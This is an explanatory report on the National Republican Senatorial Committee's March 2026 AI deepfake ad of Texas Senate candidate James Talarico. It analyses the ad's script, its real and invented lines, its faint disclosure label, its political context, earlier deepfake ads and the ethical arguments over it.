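# The NRSC's AI deepfake ad of Texas Senate candidate James Talarico (March 2026)

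## What happened in March 2026, and who was involved?

On 11 March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party committee that works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, released an 85-second online ad attacking James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The NRSC used artificial intelligence to create a speaker who looks and sounds like Talarico. The speaker reads old tweets that Talarico wrote and, between them, makes admiring remarks that there is no evidence Talarico ever made. Small text in a corner of the screen reads "AI GENERATED". The NRSC had released AI-generated videos of Democrats before, but CNN's Daniel Dale wrote in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that this was the committee's first to show a fake candidate speaking so realistically for so long. Talarico won the seat in November,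 and whether the ad affected votes is unknown.

### The release

The NRSC gave the ad first to the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, which published *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) as an exclusive at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time on 11 March. The committee posted the video on its official social media account the same day, according to Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026). It also issued a press release with a transcript.

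In that release, the NRSC described the video as made "in part using artificial intelligence software to visualize Talarico reading his own words", but did not name the software. Journalists therefore did not have to uncover the use of AI themselves. The disclosure reached people who read the press release or the news coverage, but someone who came across the clip in a social media feed had only the video itself to judge by.

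Samantha Cantrell, a regional press secretary for the NRSC, called Talarico "the most radical, woke Democrat Texas voters have ever seen". Talarico's press secretary, JT Ennis, told the Washington Examiner that Republicans were using "stale attacks to mislead Texans". Ennis had used the same line days earlier, before the ad came out, in response to a wave of criticism over Talarico's old posts. The reply the Examiner printed did not mention AI.

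### The committee and the campaigns

The NRSC describes itself as the only national organisation devoted solely to electing Republicans to the Senate and strengthening their majority there. It dates from 1916, and Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina has chaired it since 2025. It helps candidates with fundraising, budgets, election law, research and messaging, but US law treats it differently from a candidate's own campaign.

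The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, considers a person a candidate for Congress once they raise or spend more than $5,000. The candidate must then designate a campaign committee, which the FEC calls an "authorized committee", to receive and spend money for the campaign. A party committee represents the party and can spend money to influence federal elections without being part of any candidate's campaign.

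A party can put money behind a candidate in three main ways, which the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) sets out:

- It can give money directly to the campaign, up to $5,000 per candidate for each election.
- It can buy things for the campaign, such as advertising or polling, and discuss the purchase with the campaign. These are coordinated expenditures. When the ad came out, federal law still capped them, for a 2026 Senate race, at between $130,600 and about $4.1 million depending on the state's population.
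- It can spend without any limit, provided it does not coordinate with the candidate. These are independent expenditures.

The Supreme Court struck down the cap on coordinated party spending on 30 June 2026, more than three months after the ad. The NRSC had brought the case in November 2022 with the party's House campaign committee and two Republican politicians. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court held that the limits violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

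According to the Congressional Research Service, parties might choose independent spending to distance a campaign from a potentially controversial purchase, such as advertising that attacks an opponent. Whether the NRSC reasoned that way about the Talarico ad is unknown. The FEC's *Making disbursements as a party* says that a party committee must report all its disbursements, but the NRSC's press release gave neither the cost of the ad nor the category of spending. The ad came from the NRSC rather than from either of the two Republicans then competing for the Texas nomination.

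### Talarico and the Democratic primary

Talarico was 36 in March 2026 and had represented an Austin-area district in the Texas House of Representatives since November 2018. He had taught sixth-grade English in San Antonio before entering politics, and he studied at a Presbyterian seminary while in office. Barrow, Figueroa and Beaumont (2026), in *Democrat James Talarico wins Senate primary in Texas*, described him as a candidate who quotes Scripture, rarely raises his voice and regularly criticises Christian nationalism. He was also a joint author of a 2025 Texas law that requires social media platforms to remove sexually explicit deepfakes when people report them.

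Few people outside his district knew Talarico until he began appearing widely in videos and podcasts. In 2025 his speeches against a bill to put the Ten Commandments in every public school classroom went viral and led to an appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast. In February 2026 CBS did not air an interview he was due to give to late-night host Stephen Colbert. Colbert said the network feared angering the federal broadcasting regulator under President Donald Trump. The dispute brought Talarico a burst of attention and donations.

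Talarico's opponent in the Democratic primary was Jasmine Crockett, 44, a member of Congress from Dallas with a national following for her sharp attacks on Republicans. The two had similar progressive records and differed largely in style. Crockett promised to raise Democratic turnout, while Talarico argued that he could bring in people who did not consider themselves Democrats. Beaumont and Weissert (2026) reported in *Talarico defeats Crockett in heated primary as Democrats seek first Texas Senate* that he had outspent her on television by more than four to one by late February.

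Texas held its Democratic Senate primary on 3 March. With 85% of polling locations reporting, Talarico led Jasmine Crockett 53.1% to 45.6% (Schneider, 2026, *James Talarico beats Jasmine Crockett in Democratic primary for U.S. Senate*). The Associated Press called the race for him early the next morning, and his final share was 52.4%. Crockett's campaign said on election night that it would sue over voting problems in Dallas County, where polling places had turned some voters away and sent them to other precincts. She conceded on the morning of 4 March and asked Democrats to unite.

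Republicans immediately turned to Talarico's old posts and recorded remarks. The years of posting and talking that had made him famous had also given his critics "hours and hours of material to mine", as Cooper (2026) put it in *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani with viral video star Senate candidate*. Conservatives uploaded many clips of him on race, gender, religion and immigration, some of them cut short. In one, he says the southern border should have a giant welcome mat out front, but the clip ends before he adds "and a lock on the door".

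Chris LaCivita, a Republican consultant, was working for a super PAC that supported Senator John Cornyn. Super PACs may spend without limit on an election so long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. LaCivita suggested that a 2021 post by Talarico was "great ad copy". In it, Talarico called radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country. He had written it in response to mass shootings of Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. Within a week, the post was the first tweet in the NRSC's ad. No evidence connects LaCivita's suggestion with the committee's choice, and the post was already circulating widely by then.

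### A Republican contest without a winner

On 11 March the Democrats had a nominee but the Republicans did not. If no candidate wins a majority in a Texas primary, the top two go on to a second vote, called a runoff, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas primary election results for U.S. Senate, attorney general and more* (2026). In the Republican primary on 3 March, Cornyn and Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, took the top two places, and their runoff was set for 26 May. Wesley Hunt, a member of Congress, came a distant third, but his presence in the race made it harder for anyone to reach 50%.

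Cornyn, who first won the seat in 2002, was seeking a fifth term with the backing of the NRSC and the Republican leaders in the Senate. Paxton had been attorney general since 2015 and was a favourite of Trump's supporters. But the Texas House had impeached him in 2023 on corruption charges, of which the state Senate acquitted him, and his wife had accused him of infidelity. Beaumont and Weissert reported that Senate leaders worried that nominating Paxton would make Texas harder to hold and require the party to spend money there that it could better use elsewhere. Cornyn and allied groups had already spent at least $64 million on television advertising for the primary since the previous July.

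In March, it was unclear whether Cornyn or Paxton would win the runoff. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, collected some of the commentary. Liz Crampton of *Politico* saw "surprising strength for Cornyn", who had trailed in most public polls before the primary. *Punchbowl News* wrote that the runoff favoured Paxton because its voters would be fewer and more conservative. Trump had endorsed neither man, and on the day the NRSC released its ad, party leaders in Washington were still pleading with him to choose Cornyn.

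The NRSC attacked the Democratic nominee nearly eleven weeks before it would learn whether its own candidate had won the Republican nomination. An ad about Talarico's old tweets could help either Republican.

The seat mattered to both parties because control of the Senate was at stake. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats after the 2024 elections, and Democrats needed a net gain of four for a majority. A Democratic win in Texas would have been unusual. No Democrat had won a Senate race there since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, or any statewide race since 1994. Trump had carried the state by nearly 14 percentage points in 2024, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had won re-election that year by more than eight.

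Trump told *Politico* that Talarico was "a terribly weak candidate" and would be easier to beat than Crockett. But according to Barrow and colleagues, the conventional view was that Talarico was the stronger of the two Democrats for November, especially if the Republicans nominated Paxton. Democrats were hoping they would.

### What the terms mean

A deepfake is realistic video or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do on camera. A video can be a deepfake even when its subject wrote part of the script. Talarico wrote the tweets, but he "never filmed that video", as Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) put it. The fact-checkers at PolitiFact (2026) also distinguished the real posts from the fake footage of him reading them.

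The NRSC called the Talarico video a "digital ad", a term for a political ad that a campaign or committee releases online instead of on broadcast television. The term covers both ordinary posts on the sponsor's own account and ads that the sponsor pays a platform to show people.

A disclosure label is on-screen text telling viewers that content is AI-generated. The ad's label was the words "AI GENERATED" in the corner of the picture, which the NRSC called an "AI disclaimer" and the Washington Examiner called a "watermark". "Disclaimer" can mislead here because in American campaign finance law it usually means the notice saying who paid for an ad.

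Making a talking likeness of someone requires imitating their voice and their face. Voice-cloning software starts with a recording of the person, which may be less than a minute long. A neural network trained on many other speakers converts the recording into a set of numbers that describe how the voice sounds, and a speech generator uses them to turn any script into speech in that voice. For the face, a video model combines a photograph or clip of the person with the new audio to produce frames in which the lips, eyes and head move in time with the words. Some tools change only the mouth in existing footage, others create the whole scene, and some newer models generate picture and sound together. None of this requires the person's cooperation, and a politician's online interviews can provide hours of source material. It is not known which images or recordings of Talarico the NRSC used.

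### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Texas holds its primaries. Talarico beats Crockett; Cornyn and Paxton advance to a runoff. |
| 4 March | The Associated Press calls the Democratic race, and Crockett concedes. |
| 11 March | The NRSC releases the AI-generated ad. |
| 19 May | Trump endorses Paxton. |
| 26 May | Paxton defeats Cornyn in the Republican runoff. |
| 30 June | The Supreme Court strikes down the limits on coordinated party spending. |
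| 3 November | Talarico defeats Paxton in the general election. |

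## What does the ad show, and how was it made?

The NRSC staged the ad as a mock recital. A narrator announces "a dramatic reading" of Talarico's "most memorable tweets", and the fake Talarico then reads five of them to the camera. He wears a blazer and an open-collared shirt, and Reuters describes him beaming in front of a Texas flag at the opening. The text of each tweet appears on the screen as he reads it and, according to the Democratic strategist Max Flugrath, covers his mouth. Flugrath's opinion piece in The Bulwark, *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*, describes the ad's look and sound in more detail than the news reports do. He writes about the ad's purpose as an opponent, but his description of the ad mostly agrees with the reporters'.

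### The script, line by line

The NRSC's transcript has three speakers: a narrator, a second voice that repeats odd words, and "AI James Talarico". The table sorts each line into words from a real tweet, invented commentary (remarks that no source shows Talarico made) and added voices. It summarizes the longer tweets, but the word counts are for the full lines.

| Speaker | Line | Kind | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
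| Narrator | Introduces the "dramatic reading" | Added voice | 11 |
| Fake Talarico | "Oh I remember this one." | Invented | 5 |
| Fake Talarico | "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." | Tweet | 12 |
| Second voice | "White men" | Added voice | 2 |
| Fake Talarico | "So true, so true." | Invented | 4 |
| Fake Talarico | "Oh I love this one too!" | Invented | 6 |
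| Fake Talarico | The Texas Capitol can be hostile to trans people, so his office has put pronouns on its business cards | Tweet | 43 |
| Fake Talarico | "Oh this one is touching." | Invented | 5 |
| Fake Talarico | Christians used scripture to justify "bullying trans kids", and he told them that in his faith "God is non-binary" | Tweet | 20 |
| Second voice | "#txlege" | Added voice | 1 |
| Fake Talarico | "There but for the grace of God go I": as a white man he could have been radicalised too, but he was taught better | Tweet | 48 |
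| Second voice | "White boy" | Added voice | 2 |
| Fake Talarico | "Should have been a preacher." | Invented | 5 |
| Fake Talarico | "Oh and best for last!" | Invented | 5 |
| Fake Talarico | A video reminds him of being the only teenage boy at a women's march in 2004 | Tweet | 20 |
| Narrator | Closes the "dramatic reading" | Added voice | 12 |

Of the 173 words the fake Talarico speaks, 143 come from the five tweets and 30 (about 17%) from the six invented remarks.

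Those 30 words are spread throughout the ad. An invented remark introduces four of the five tweets, while the comment on the "grace of God" tweet comes after the second voice has repeated "white boy". "Oh I remember this one" does little more than introduce a tweet, but most of the other remarks express approval. They make the fake Talarico seem delighted in 2026 with what he wrote years earlier. The real Talarico was more guarded in a New York Times interview after the primary, quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026). He stood by the principles behind the posts but added that he "probably would have said them differently".

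The ad has Talarico joke, "Should have been a preacher," an odd line for a seminarian who hoped to become a minister. It may be a deliberate dig at that ambition.

The published transcript does not match the soundtrack exactly. Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, quotes one of the invented remarks as "oh, this one is so touching", while the transcript has no "so". If Dale heard it correctly, the count rises to 31 invented words out of 174, or about 18%. The transcript also misspells Talarico's name once and omits two sounds that The Bulwark describes, the second voice repeating the word "pronouns" and a scream after the last tweet. The scream is a sound effect known as "FAHH", which TikTok users began adding in 2025 to clips of painful hits and embarrassing failures.

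Reuters described the second voice as a whisper, and Flugrath described it as a deep, hollow reverb. It mostly repeats words about race and gender. (The exception, "#txlege", is a hashtag for posts about the Texas Legislature, and was presumably part of the tweet.) The first echo broadens the meaning of the line it follows. The fake Talarico correctly quotes the real Talarico's sentence about "radicalized white men", but the second voice then repeats only "white men". The NRSC also dropped "radicalized" in its press release, which lists among the posts one "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country".

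### Where the tweets came from

Four of the tweets date from 2021 and one from 2013, according to Dale. None is from the Senate campaign.

The first and fourth tweets in the ad, both about white men, come from a single thread. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, dates it to 18 March 2021. Two days earlier, a gunman had killed eight people at three spas in Atlanta. Fox News reported on the thread in 2025, shortly after Talarico entered the Senate race, and said the shooting had prompted it.

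The NRSC's press release called the posts in the ad "recently resurfaced", which is a stretch for this thread. NRSC spokesperson Joanna Rodriguez had attacked Talarico in a statement for that 2025 Fox News story, so the committee had known about the thread for months.

The fake Talarico leaves out the start of the tweet about radicalised white men. The tweet opened with three short fragments about victims. The first was "Black Americans in a church", and the other two were about Mexican Americans in a store and Asian Americans in a spa. Talarico was presumably referring to the shootings in Charleston in 2015 and El Paso in 2019, as well as the one in Atlanta. The sentence about the greatest domestic terrorist threat followed. Without the fragments, a conclusion he drew from three massacres becomes a remark about white men that seems to come from nowhere.

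His next tweet linked to a CNN article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term, which had found that white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat, according to The Texas Tribune. That is good support for the earlier tweet, though not an exact match, because the department described people by ideology and Talarico described them by race and sex. Karlis, a journalist at the San Antonio Current, also defended the tweet as accurate, but cited a Homeland Security report from May 2021. Talarico could not have relied on that report, which came out two months after he posted.

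The passage beginning "There but for the grace of God go I" came later in the thread. Fox News (2026) quoted the tweet in the same words as the transcript, so the NRSC moved the tweet but did not trim it. In the thread, it leads from the shootings to a proposal about schools. Talarico said he could have been radicalised too, and credited what he was taught as a child. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Bible-Thumping Democrat Says White People Spread ‘Virus Of Racism’* reports that he then blamed 4chan, YouTube and Parler for radicalising a generation of white boys and said that public schools must respond. He promised to co-author a bill to teach "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and said he had filed another that would make larger school districts hire an officer for it.

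The ad separates the two tweets from this thread with 78 words in which the fake Talarico talks about pronouns and God and praises himself. The "grace of God" tweet comes after "God is non-binary", with only the whispered hashtag in between. The tweet's key phrase, "the same radicalization", is no longer near what it refers to. Viewers who remember the opening line can work out the meaning, but others will mostly hear a white man apologising for being white.

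The full thread might not have helped Talarico with conservative voters. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, criticized the policy Talarico proposed in the same thread, attacking his "crazy DEI mandates". The missing context matters most for whether Talarico was condemning white men in general, and the ad is misleading on that point.

In a 2021 tweet, Talarico wrote that his office was the first in the Capitol's history to add pronouns to its official business cards, as a way of telling trans Texans they were welcome. It is unclear what prompted the tweet. The ad appears to use it without significant cuts.

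Talarico's tweet about God summarised a speech he had made in the Texas House in 2021. The Texas Tribune reported that he was opposing a bill to make school pupils compete on sports teams matching their biological sex. O'Neil (2026), in *NOTE TO TALARICO*, a column attacking his theology, identifies the bill as HB 25. The House debated it on 14 October 2021, according to its *House Journal* (2021). The Daily Caller News Foundation instead connected the speech with a bill on "child sex-change operations". That looks like a mistake, since the Tribune's report and O'Neil's hostile column agree that the subject was sport.

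In the speech, Talarico defended the line by saying that the opening of Genesis uses two Hebrew words for God, one a masculine noun and the other a feminine one. He concluded that God is "both masculine and feminine and everything in between". He has since said that he meant to be provocative and that his point was that God is beyond gender. None of this is in the ad, but it was Talarico, not the NRSC, who cut the argument when he condensed the speech into a tweet. The tweet is also harsher in one respect. On the House floor he had objected to Christians who used scripture "to justify hurting children", and in the tweet this became "bullying trans kids".

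The last tweet, about the March for Women's Lives, is from 2013, five years before Talarico won his seat in the Texas House. It begins "This video brings back memories", but the ad doesn't show which video he meant. The march took place in Washington on 25 April 2004, when he was about 14. He called it Planned Parenthood's march, but the National Organization for Women was the main organiser and Planned Parenthood was one of several groups that joined it, according to EBSCO's *March for Women's Lives*. An estimated one million people attended, so he was surely joking when he called himself "the only teenage boy" there.

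### The "open borders" charge

In the press release, Samantha Cantrell of the NRSC said that voters would reject Talarico's "extreme statements praising transgenderism, twisting Christian beliefs, and advocating for open borders". The first two charges correspond to tweets in the ad, but no line in the transcript mentions borders, immigration, asylum or deportation.

Cantrell may have been talking about Talarico's record in general, since she did not say that all three kinds of statement are in the video. But the Washington Examiner used the same words to describe what the AI-generated Talarico narrates. Someone who read only that article would reasonably expect the video to include a statement about the border.

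"Open borders" is also not a fair summary of his position, though Abbott told Fox News host Sean Hannity that Talarico had voted for "open border policies". The Texas Tribune reported that Talarico wanted to reform the asylum system, modernise ports of entry to detect threats better, and create a path to legal status for some unauthorised migrants. He thought immigration officers should prioritise deporting criminals. On his campaign website he wrote that the country could welcome strangers and also "keep people out who mean to do us harm". He was proposing a border with controls, though Republicans can argue that his proposals would let in or legalise too many people.

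### The label on the screen

The words "AI GENERATED" are on the screen for nearly all of the 85 seconds, but their size and darkness change. Dale described three stages:

| Part of the ad | Label |
|---|---|
| Soon after the start, for about three seconds | Small text in the bottom right corner, above the NRSC's logo |
| While the fake Talarico speaks, for more than a minute | Even smaller and fainter text in the same corner |
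| The last five seconds | The slightly larger, darker text again |

The more legible version of the label is therefore visible for about eight seconds, or 9% of the ad. It appears near the beginning and at the end, when the narrator introduces and closes the reading. The label is faintest while the fake Talarico is talking, when viewers most need it.

Nobody in the transcript says that the speaker is AI-generated, so a person who listens without looking closely at the screen gets no disclosure. The narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading", which hints that something is staged. But the phrase doesn't tell viewers that Talarico didn't film it, since a politician could film a dramatic reading of his own tweets.

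News organisations and critics said the label was hard to see. Reuters called the lettering "easy-to-miss". Public Citizen, a liberal consumer group that wanted the NRSC to take the ad down, called the label "all but invisible" in its statement *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*. Even the conservative Washington Examiner, which reported the disclosure without criticism, called it small.

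Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in digital forensics, missed the label when he first watched the video. He told Dale that the "faint, small font" did not come close to appropriate disclosure, because the average person scrolling through X or YouTube would not notice it. This was one person's first viewing, and experiments on labels better show what ordinary viewers notice. Still, Farid examines fakes for a living and should be more alert to such a label than most people.

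### How convincing the fake is

Farid thought the face and voice were "very good" and called the result "hyper-realistic". He mentioned only one technical flaw, a slight misalignment between audio and video. He did not think most people would immediately know the video was fake.

Farid gave this brief assessment by email, and Dale's article does not describe any software analysis of the file. His assessment adds a judgement of the fake's quality to the NRSC's own disclosure, and suggests that viewers could not rely on spotting the fake by eye. A small mismatch between lips and sound is a weak clue because genuine videos often have one too, after editing or a poor upload.

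The tweets on the screen cover Talarico's mouth, which may have made the flaw harder to see. Flugrath argued that the NRSC covered it to make him seem harder to read and subtly "off". Covering it would also hide errors in the lip movements, which are among the harder things for a video model to get right. Or the designer may have wanted the text in the middle of the picture. The NRSC has not explained the choice.

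### What is known about the production

The NRSC said it used AI for "part" of the video but did not specify which part. The fake Talarico's face and movements are clearly synthetic. His voice probably is too, although a human impressionist could have supplied it. The flag behind him could be AI-generated or an ordinary photograph. The narrator and the second voice could be people or software.

The NRSC also did not say whether its own staff or an outside firm made the ad. The software, the cost and the amount of human editing are unknown too, but someone had to choose and arrange the tweets and add the echoes and the scream.

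The NRSC was least forthcoming about who wrote or approved the invented remarks. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the words were Talarico's own and that the committee had only visualised them. That defence covers only the 143 words from the tweets, and the source had no comment when asked about the other remarks.

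## Is it still a fake if the words are real?

The week the ad came out, Democratic consultant Reed Elman, senior vice president of campaigns at HGCreative, coined the term "deep-not-so-fake" for a deepfake in which the person speaks words they really wrote or said elsewhere.

Elman predicted "more of those synthetic voiceovers" on a panel of Democrats at the Reed Awards, an event for political consultants in Charleston, South Carolina. *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'*, a report on the panel in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, discusses three earlier ads and does not mention Talarico. The conference ran on 11 and 12 March, according to the magazine's event page, *Charleston Gaillard Center*, so the NRSC released its ad on the first evening.

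### The earlier cases

One of the three ads was the NRSC's own October 2025 video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In it, an AI-generated Schumer repeats "Every day gets better for us", a remark about that autumn's government shutdown that the real Schumer had made in a print interview.

Fannie Mae, a mortgage company under government control, released another in January 2026, a one-minute ad in which a clone of President Trump's voice promises an "all new Fannie Mae". The Trump administration had given permission, according to *An AI-generated version of Trump's voice is used in ad* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), but who made the clone is unknown. The Daily Beast quotes the small disclaimer at the bottom of the picture: "The audio of President Trump is AI-generated and used with permission." Trump shared the ad on his own account in September.

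The last was a fake radio ad that Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, posted on 20 January, the day Governor Maura Healey launched her re-election campaign. In the ad, an AI-generated Healey boasts that more than 5,000 employers have closed their doors and takes credit for high electricity rates, according to WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026). Shortsleeve's caption presented this as how her ads might sound "if she was honest". The ad itself did not disclose the use of AI, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026). His campaign called it a parody but insisted there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance".

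Only the Schumer video really fits Elman's term. Trump's clone read a script for an ad, and Healey never said the words in hers.

A closer precedent for the Talarico ad is a July 2023 television ad made for Iowa by Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting Ron DeSantis for the Republican presidential nomination. In it, an AI imitation of Trump's voice attacks the state's governor, Kim Reynolds, in words Trump had written on Truth Social, his social media platform. The Gazette's *Ron DeSantis-aligned PAC uses AI-generated Trump voice in new ad* (2023) reports that the text appeared on screen while the voice read it. The PAC told Lead Stories that it had "utilized technology to give voice to Donald Trump's words" (*Pro-DeSantis PAC Ad Does NOT Use Real Recording Of Donald Trump's Voice*, 2023). The ad left out the start of the post, where Trump wrote that he loved Iowa.

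The 2023 ad did not explicitly tell viewers that the voice wasn't Trump's, according to CBS News' *Super PAC supporting DeSantis targets Trump in Iowa*. Chris LaCivita, then a senior adviser to Trump's campaign, called the ad a "desperate attempt" to "deceive the American public", even though its wording was accurate. In 2026 LaCivita recommended Talarico's tweet as ad copy, which didn't contradict his earlier criticism because he was talking about the tweet and not an AI reading of it.

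| Ad | Are the words the person's own? | Did the person's side agree? | Disclosure of AI in the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump (Never Back Down, July 2023) | Yes, from a social media post | No | None |
| Schumer (NRSC, October 2025) | Yes, from a print interview | No | Small label |
| Trump (Fannie Mae, January 2026) | No, a script for the ad | Yes | Small disclaimer |
| Healey (Shortsleeve, January 2026) | No | No | None, though the caption hints at parody |
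| Talarico (NRSC, March 2026) | About 83% of them | No | Small label |

All of these videos are deepfakes, even if the words in them are real. The technical review *Deepfake* notes that the term has no universal definition but normally refers to media made or manipulated with deep learning, whatever the purpose. Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* concluded that the Schumer video counted as one "by any reasonable definition".

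### The case for the NRSC

In October 2025, NRSC communications director Joanna Rodriguez said, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," and called video "a way for voters to see and hear it themselves", according to an Associated Press report that Newsday carried. The source who defended the Talarico ad to Dale made the same argument and said the committee had used "a modern tool, within all legal and ethical parameters".

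This argument has considerable merit. Campaigns have always quoted their opponents without asking, and voters have an interest in knowing what a candidate has written. Gizmodo describes the traditional method, in which a narrator reads the quote in a scary voice while it appears on screen in red. Few people would call that a fraud, even though it is meant to sway viewers' feelings.

The NRSC also showed the tweets on screen, and it labelled the video, which neither Never Back Down nor Shortsleeve had done. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale that campaigns seemed to be moving towards using synthetic media openly, "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing".

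Talarico also did not disown the principles behind the tweets. Even Flugrath, who attacked the ad in The Bulwark, wrote that Republicans had in effect made "a trailer for Talarico's core values". This suggests that the ad did not simply misrepresent him.

The word "visualize", which the NRSC and its source both used, is a problem because it can mean either showing people what someone said or deciding how he felt about it. In NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), Rodriguez gave a slightly different version of her argument, saying the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown". Schumer did say the words, but the NRSC created the proud expression. It ended the video with an AI-generated close-up of him grinning, which Newsday called "some artistic license".

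### One tweet, three ways

Talarico's tweet about putting pronouns on his office's business cards is a useful test case because the NRSC appears to have used the text without significant cuts while changing how it was presented.

If an ad shows the tweet as text, viewers see what Talarico wrote, along with his name and the date if the campaign leaves them in. They have to imagine his tone. Ominous music might push them towards a sinister one, but they know the campaign added the music.

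An actor reading the same words would have to choose a tone, and could be crueller than the NRSC was, smirking all the way through "you are welcome here". Viewers would attribute the smirk to the actor or to whoever paid for the ad, and would know they were watching somebody's opinion of Talarico.

With a deepfake, someone at the NRSC or its contractor makes the same choice of tone, or leaves it to the software, but viewers who are taken in will put the result down to Talarico. The smirk becomes evidence about him. A warm and sincere reading would be just as much of an invention, though his campaign would probably have complained less. (A very good impressionist on the radio could cause the same confusion, so AI isn't strictly necessary. It makes the trick cheap and adds a face.)

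A viewer who has noticed the label can treat the fake Talarico more or less as an actor. The defence therefore depends heavily on viewers noticing the label, which Farid, a specialist in fakes, missed the first time.

The deepfake also makes old tweets seem current. Viewers would associate a tweet shown on screen with the day Talarico posted it, but the ad shows him speaking in the present, as a Senate candidate in a blazer. By the end, the fake Talarico is reciting something the real one wrote in his early twenties. The narrator calls the lines tweets, so few viewers will think he is saying them for the first time. They are more likely to conclude that he chose to revisit them during the campaign because he was pleased with them.

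Missing context is a weaker argument against video in particular. The NRSC cut the opening of the tweet about "radicalized white men", which would have distorted its meaning in plain text too. But a cut may be harder to notice in speech, because a person who stops talking seems to have finished the thought.

The NRSC could have used real footage for one of the lines. Video exists of Talarico telling the Texas House in 2021 that "God is non-binary", as Kornick reported for Fox News. If the aim was to let people see and hear him, a clip would have done it better, because it would have given voters his real face and voice and, if it ran long enough, some of his reasoning.

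### The objections, and some replies

After the Schumer video, Farid told NPR that the NRSC could have shown a picture of Schumer and overlaid the quote, "as is often done", and that nobody could reasonably call a deepfake the same thing. He told Dale that even if Talarico's tweets were real, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive.

Farid had been milder about the Never Back Down ad. In a PolitiFact article that Poynter (2023) republished, he compared it with a documentary that used an AI voice to read an email by the late chef Anthony Bourdain, and used the phrase "ethically dubious but not obviously misleading". Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thought the ad "not hugely misleading" because it did not twist Trump's message. Better technology may partly explain the change in Farid's view. CBS News described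 the Trump voice as stilted and somewhat robotic, and the ad had no talking face to match it.

An ad with music or a scary narrator also "lands differently," so that effect alone isn't enough to make an ad deceptive. Farid's argument holds only if viewers come away believing something false, in this case that Talarico sat down in 2026 and read out his old tweets with relish. A realistic video is much more likely than a screenshot to produce that belief.

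Other specialists also worry about video. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from different kinds of AI-generated content on a seven-point scale. Video deepfakes averaged 6.19 and text 5.57, with political video highest at 6.31. For health disinformation, they rated text the greatest threat. These ratings are opinions about threat, not measurements of harm, and they concern disinformation, which may not include an accurate quotation.

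Nicolas Magalhaes, vice president of video creative at the firm SBDigital, objected on slightly different grounds at the Reed Awards. He said campaigns have long clipped and remixed their opponents, but "at least they actually spoke those words". By his reasoning, a misleading clip still contains something that happened.

The shortened clip about the welcome mat at the border is a difficult case for this view. The footage is real and Talarico speaks every word, but it gives a less accurate idea of his position than the fake reading of the pronoun tweet does.

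Magalhaes made a stronger point when he said he was "extremely worried about losing the credibility of your own voice". Farid similarly told NPR that politicians who post deceptive deepfakes give the public good reason to doubt their genuine videos. An accurate script doesn't reduce that loss of trust. If anything, a fake that quotes someone correctly is harder to dismiss, and people who later learn it was fake have more reason to distrust the next real recording.

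Another panellist, Megan Sullivan of GtP Media, argued that committees would not make such videos if they had to label them as AI. The NRSC had labelled the Schumer video, but it went on to make the Talarico one. A label large enough for everyone to see might still deter committees.

### Does the speaker have to agree?

Magalhaes also objected that Schumer had not given permission, which is the clearest difference between the NRSC's ads and Fannie Mae's. When politicians agree to the use of a cloned voice, the message becomes theirs and they can answer for it. In *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, Glueck describes how Bobby Rush, a former Democratic congressman whose vocal cords had been weakened by cancer, endorsed a candidate in an AI-enhanced voice. Presumably he can answer for that message too. According to the same article, the National Democratic Training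 Committee has discouraged candidates from making deepfakes of their opponents, who are the least likely to consent.

The NRSC could rightly reply that no campaign needs permission to quote an opponent, and that politicians who could veto quotations would block every embarrassing tweet. A rule against realistic impersonation without consent would still have let the NRSC print all five tweets or hire an actor to read them. The rule would be harder to justify for parodies like Shortsleeve's, where the imitation is most of the joke.

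Consent protects the speaker more than the audience. Someone who misses the disclaimer in Fannie Mae's ad will believe that Trump recorded it, whether or not he approved it. An ad can be fine on consent but objectionable as deception, or the reverse. In its guidance, the AAPC, the trade association for American political consultants, describes a similar division in state laws, with some aimed at deceptive messages and others at the unauthorised use of a likeness.

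### Taking out the invented remarks

None of the arguments for the NRSC applies to the line "Oh I love this one too!" Talarico didn't write it, so it is neither a quotation nor a visualization of his words. The committee's side had no comment on this point. Rodriguez told Dale that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words", but didn't address the six remarks that were not his. The NRSC did print those remarks in its transcript, so it wasn't hiding them.

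An invented remark like "So true, so true" is hardly a smear, and a defender could say the ad only put into words what Talarico later confirmed, that he stands by his principles. But he also said he would probably have phrased the posts differently, and the deepfake shows him with no such doubts. A voter who comes across a five-year-old tweet may well wonder whether the candidate still thinks that way, and the NRSC made up his answer.

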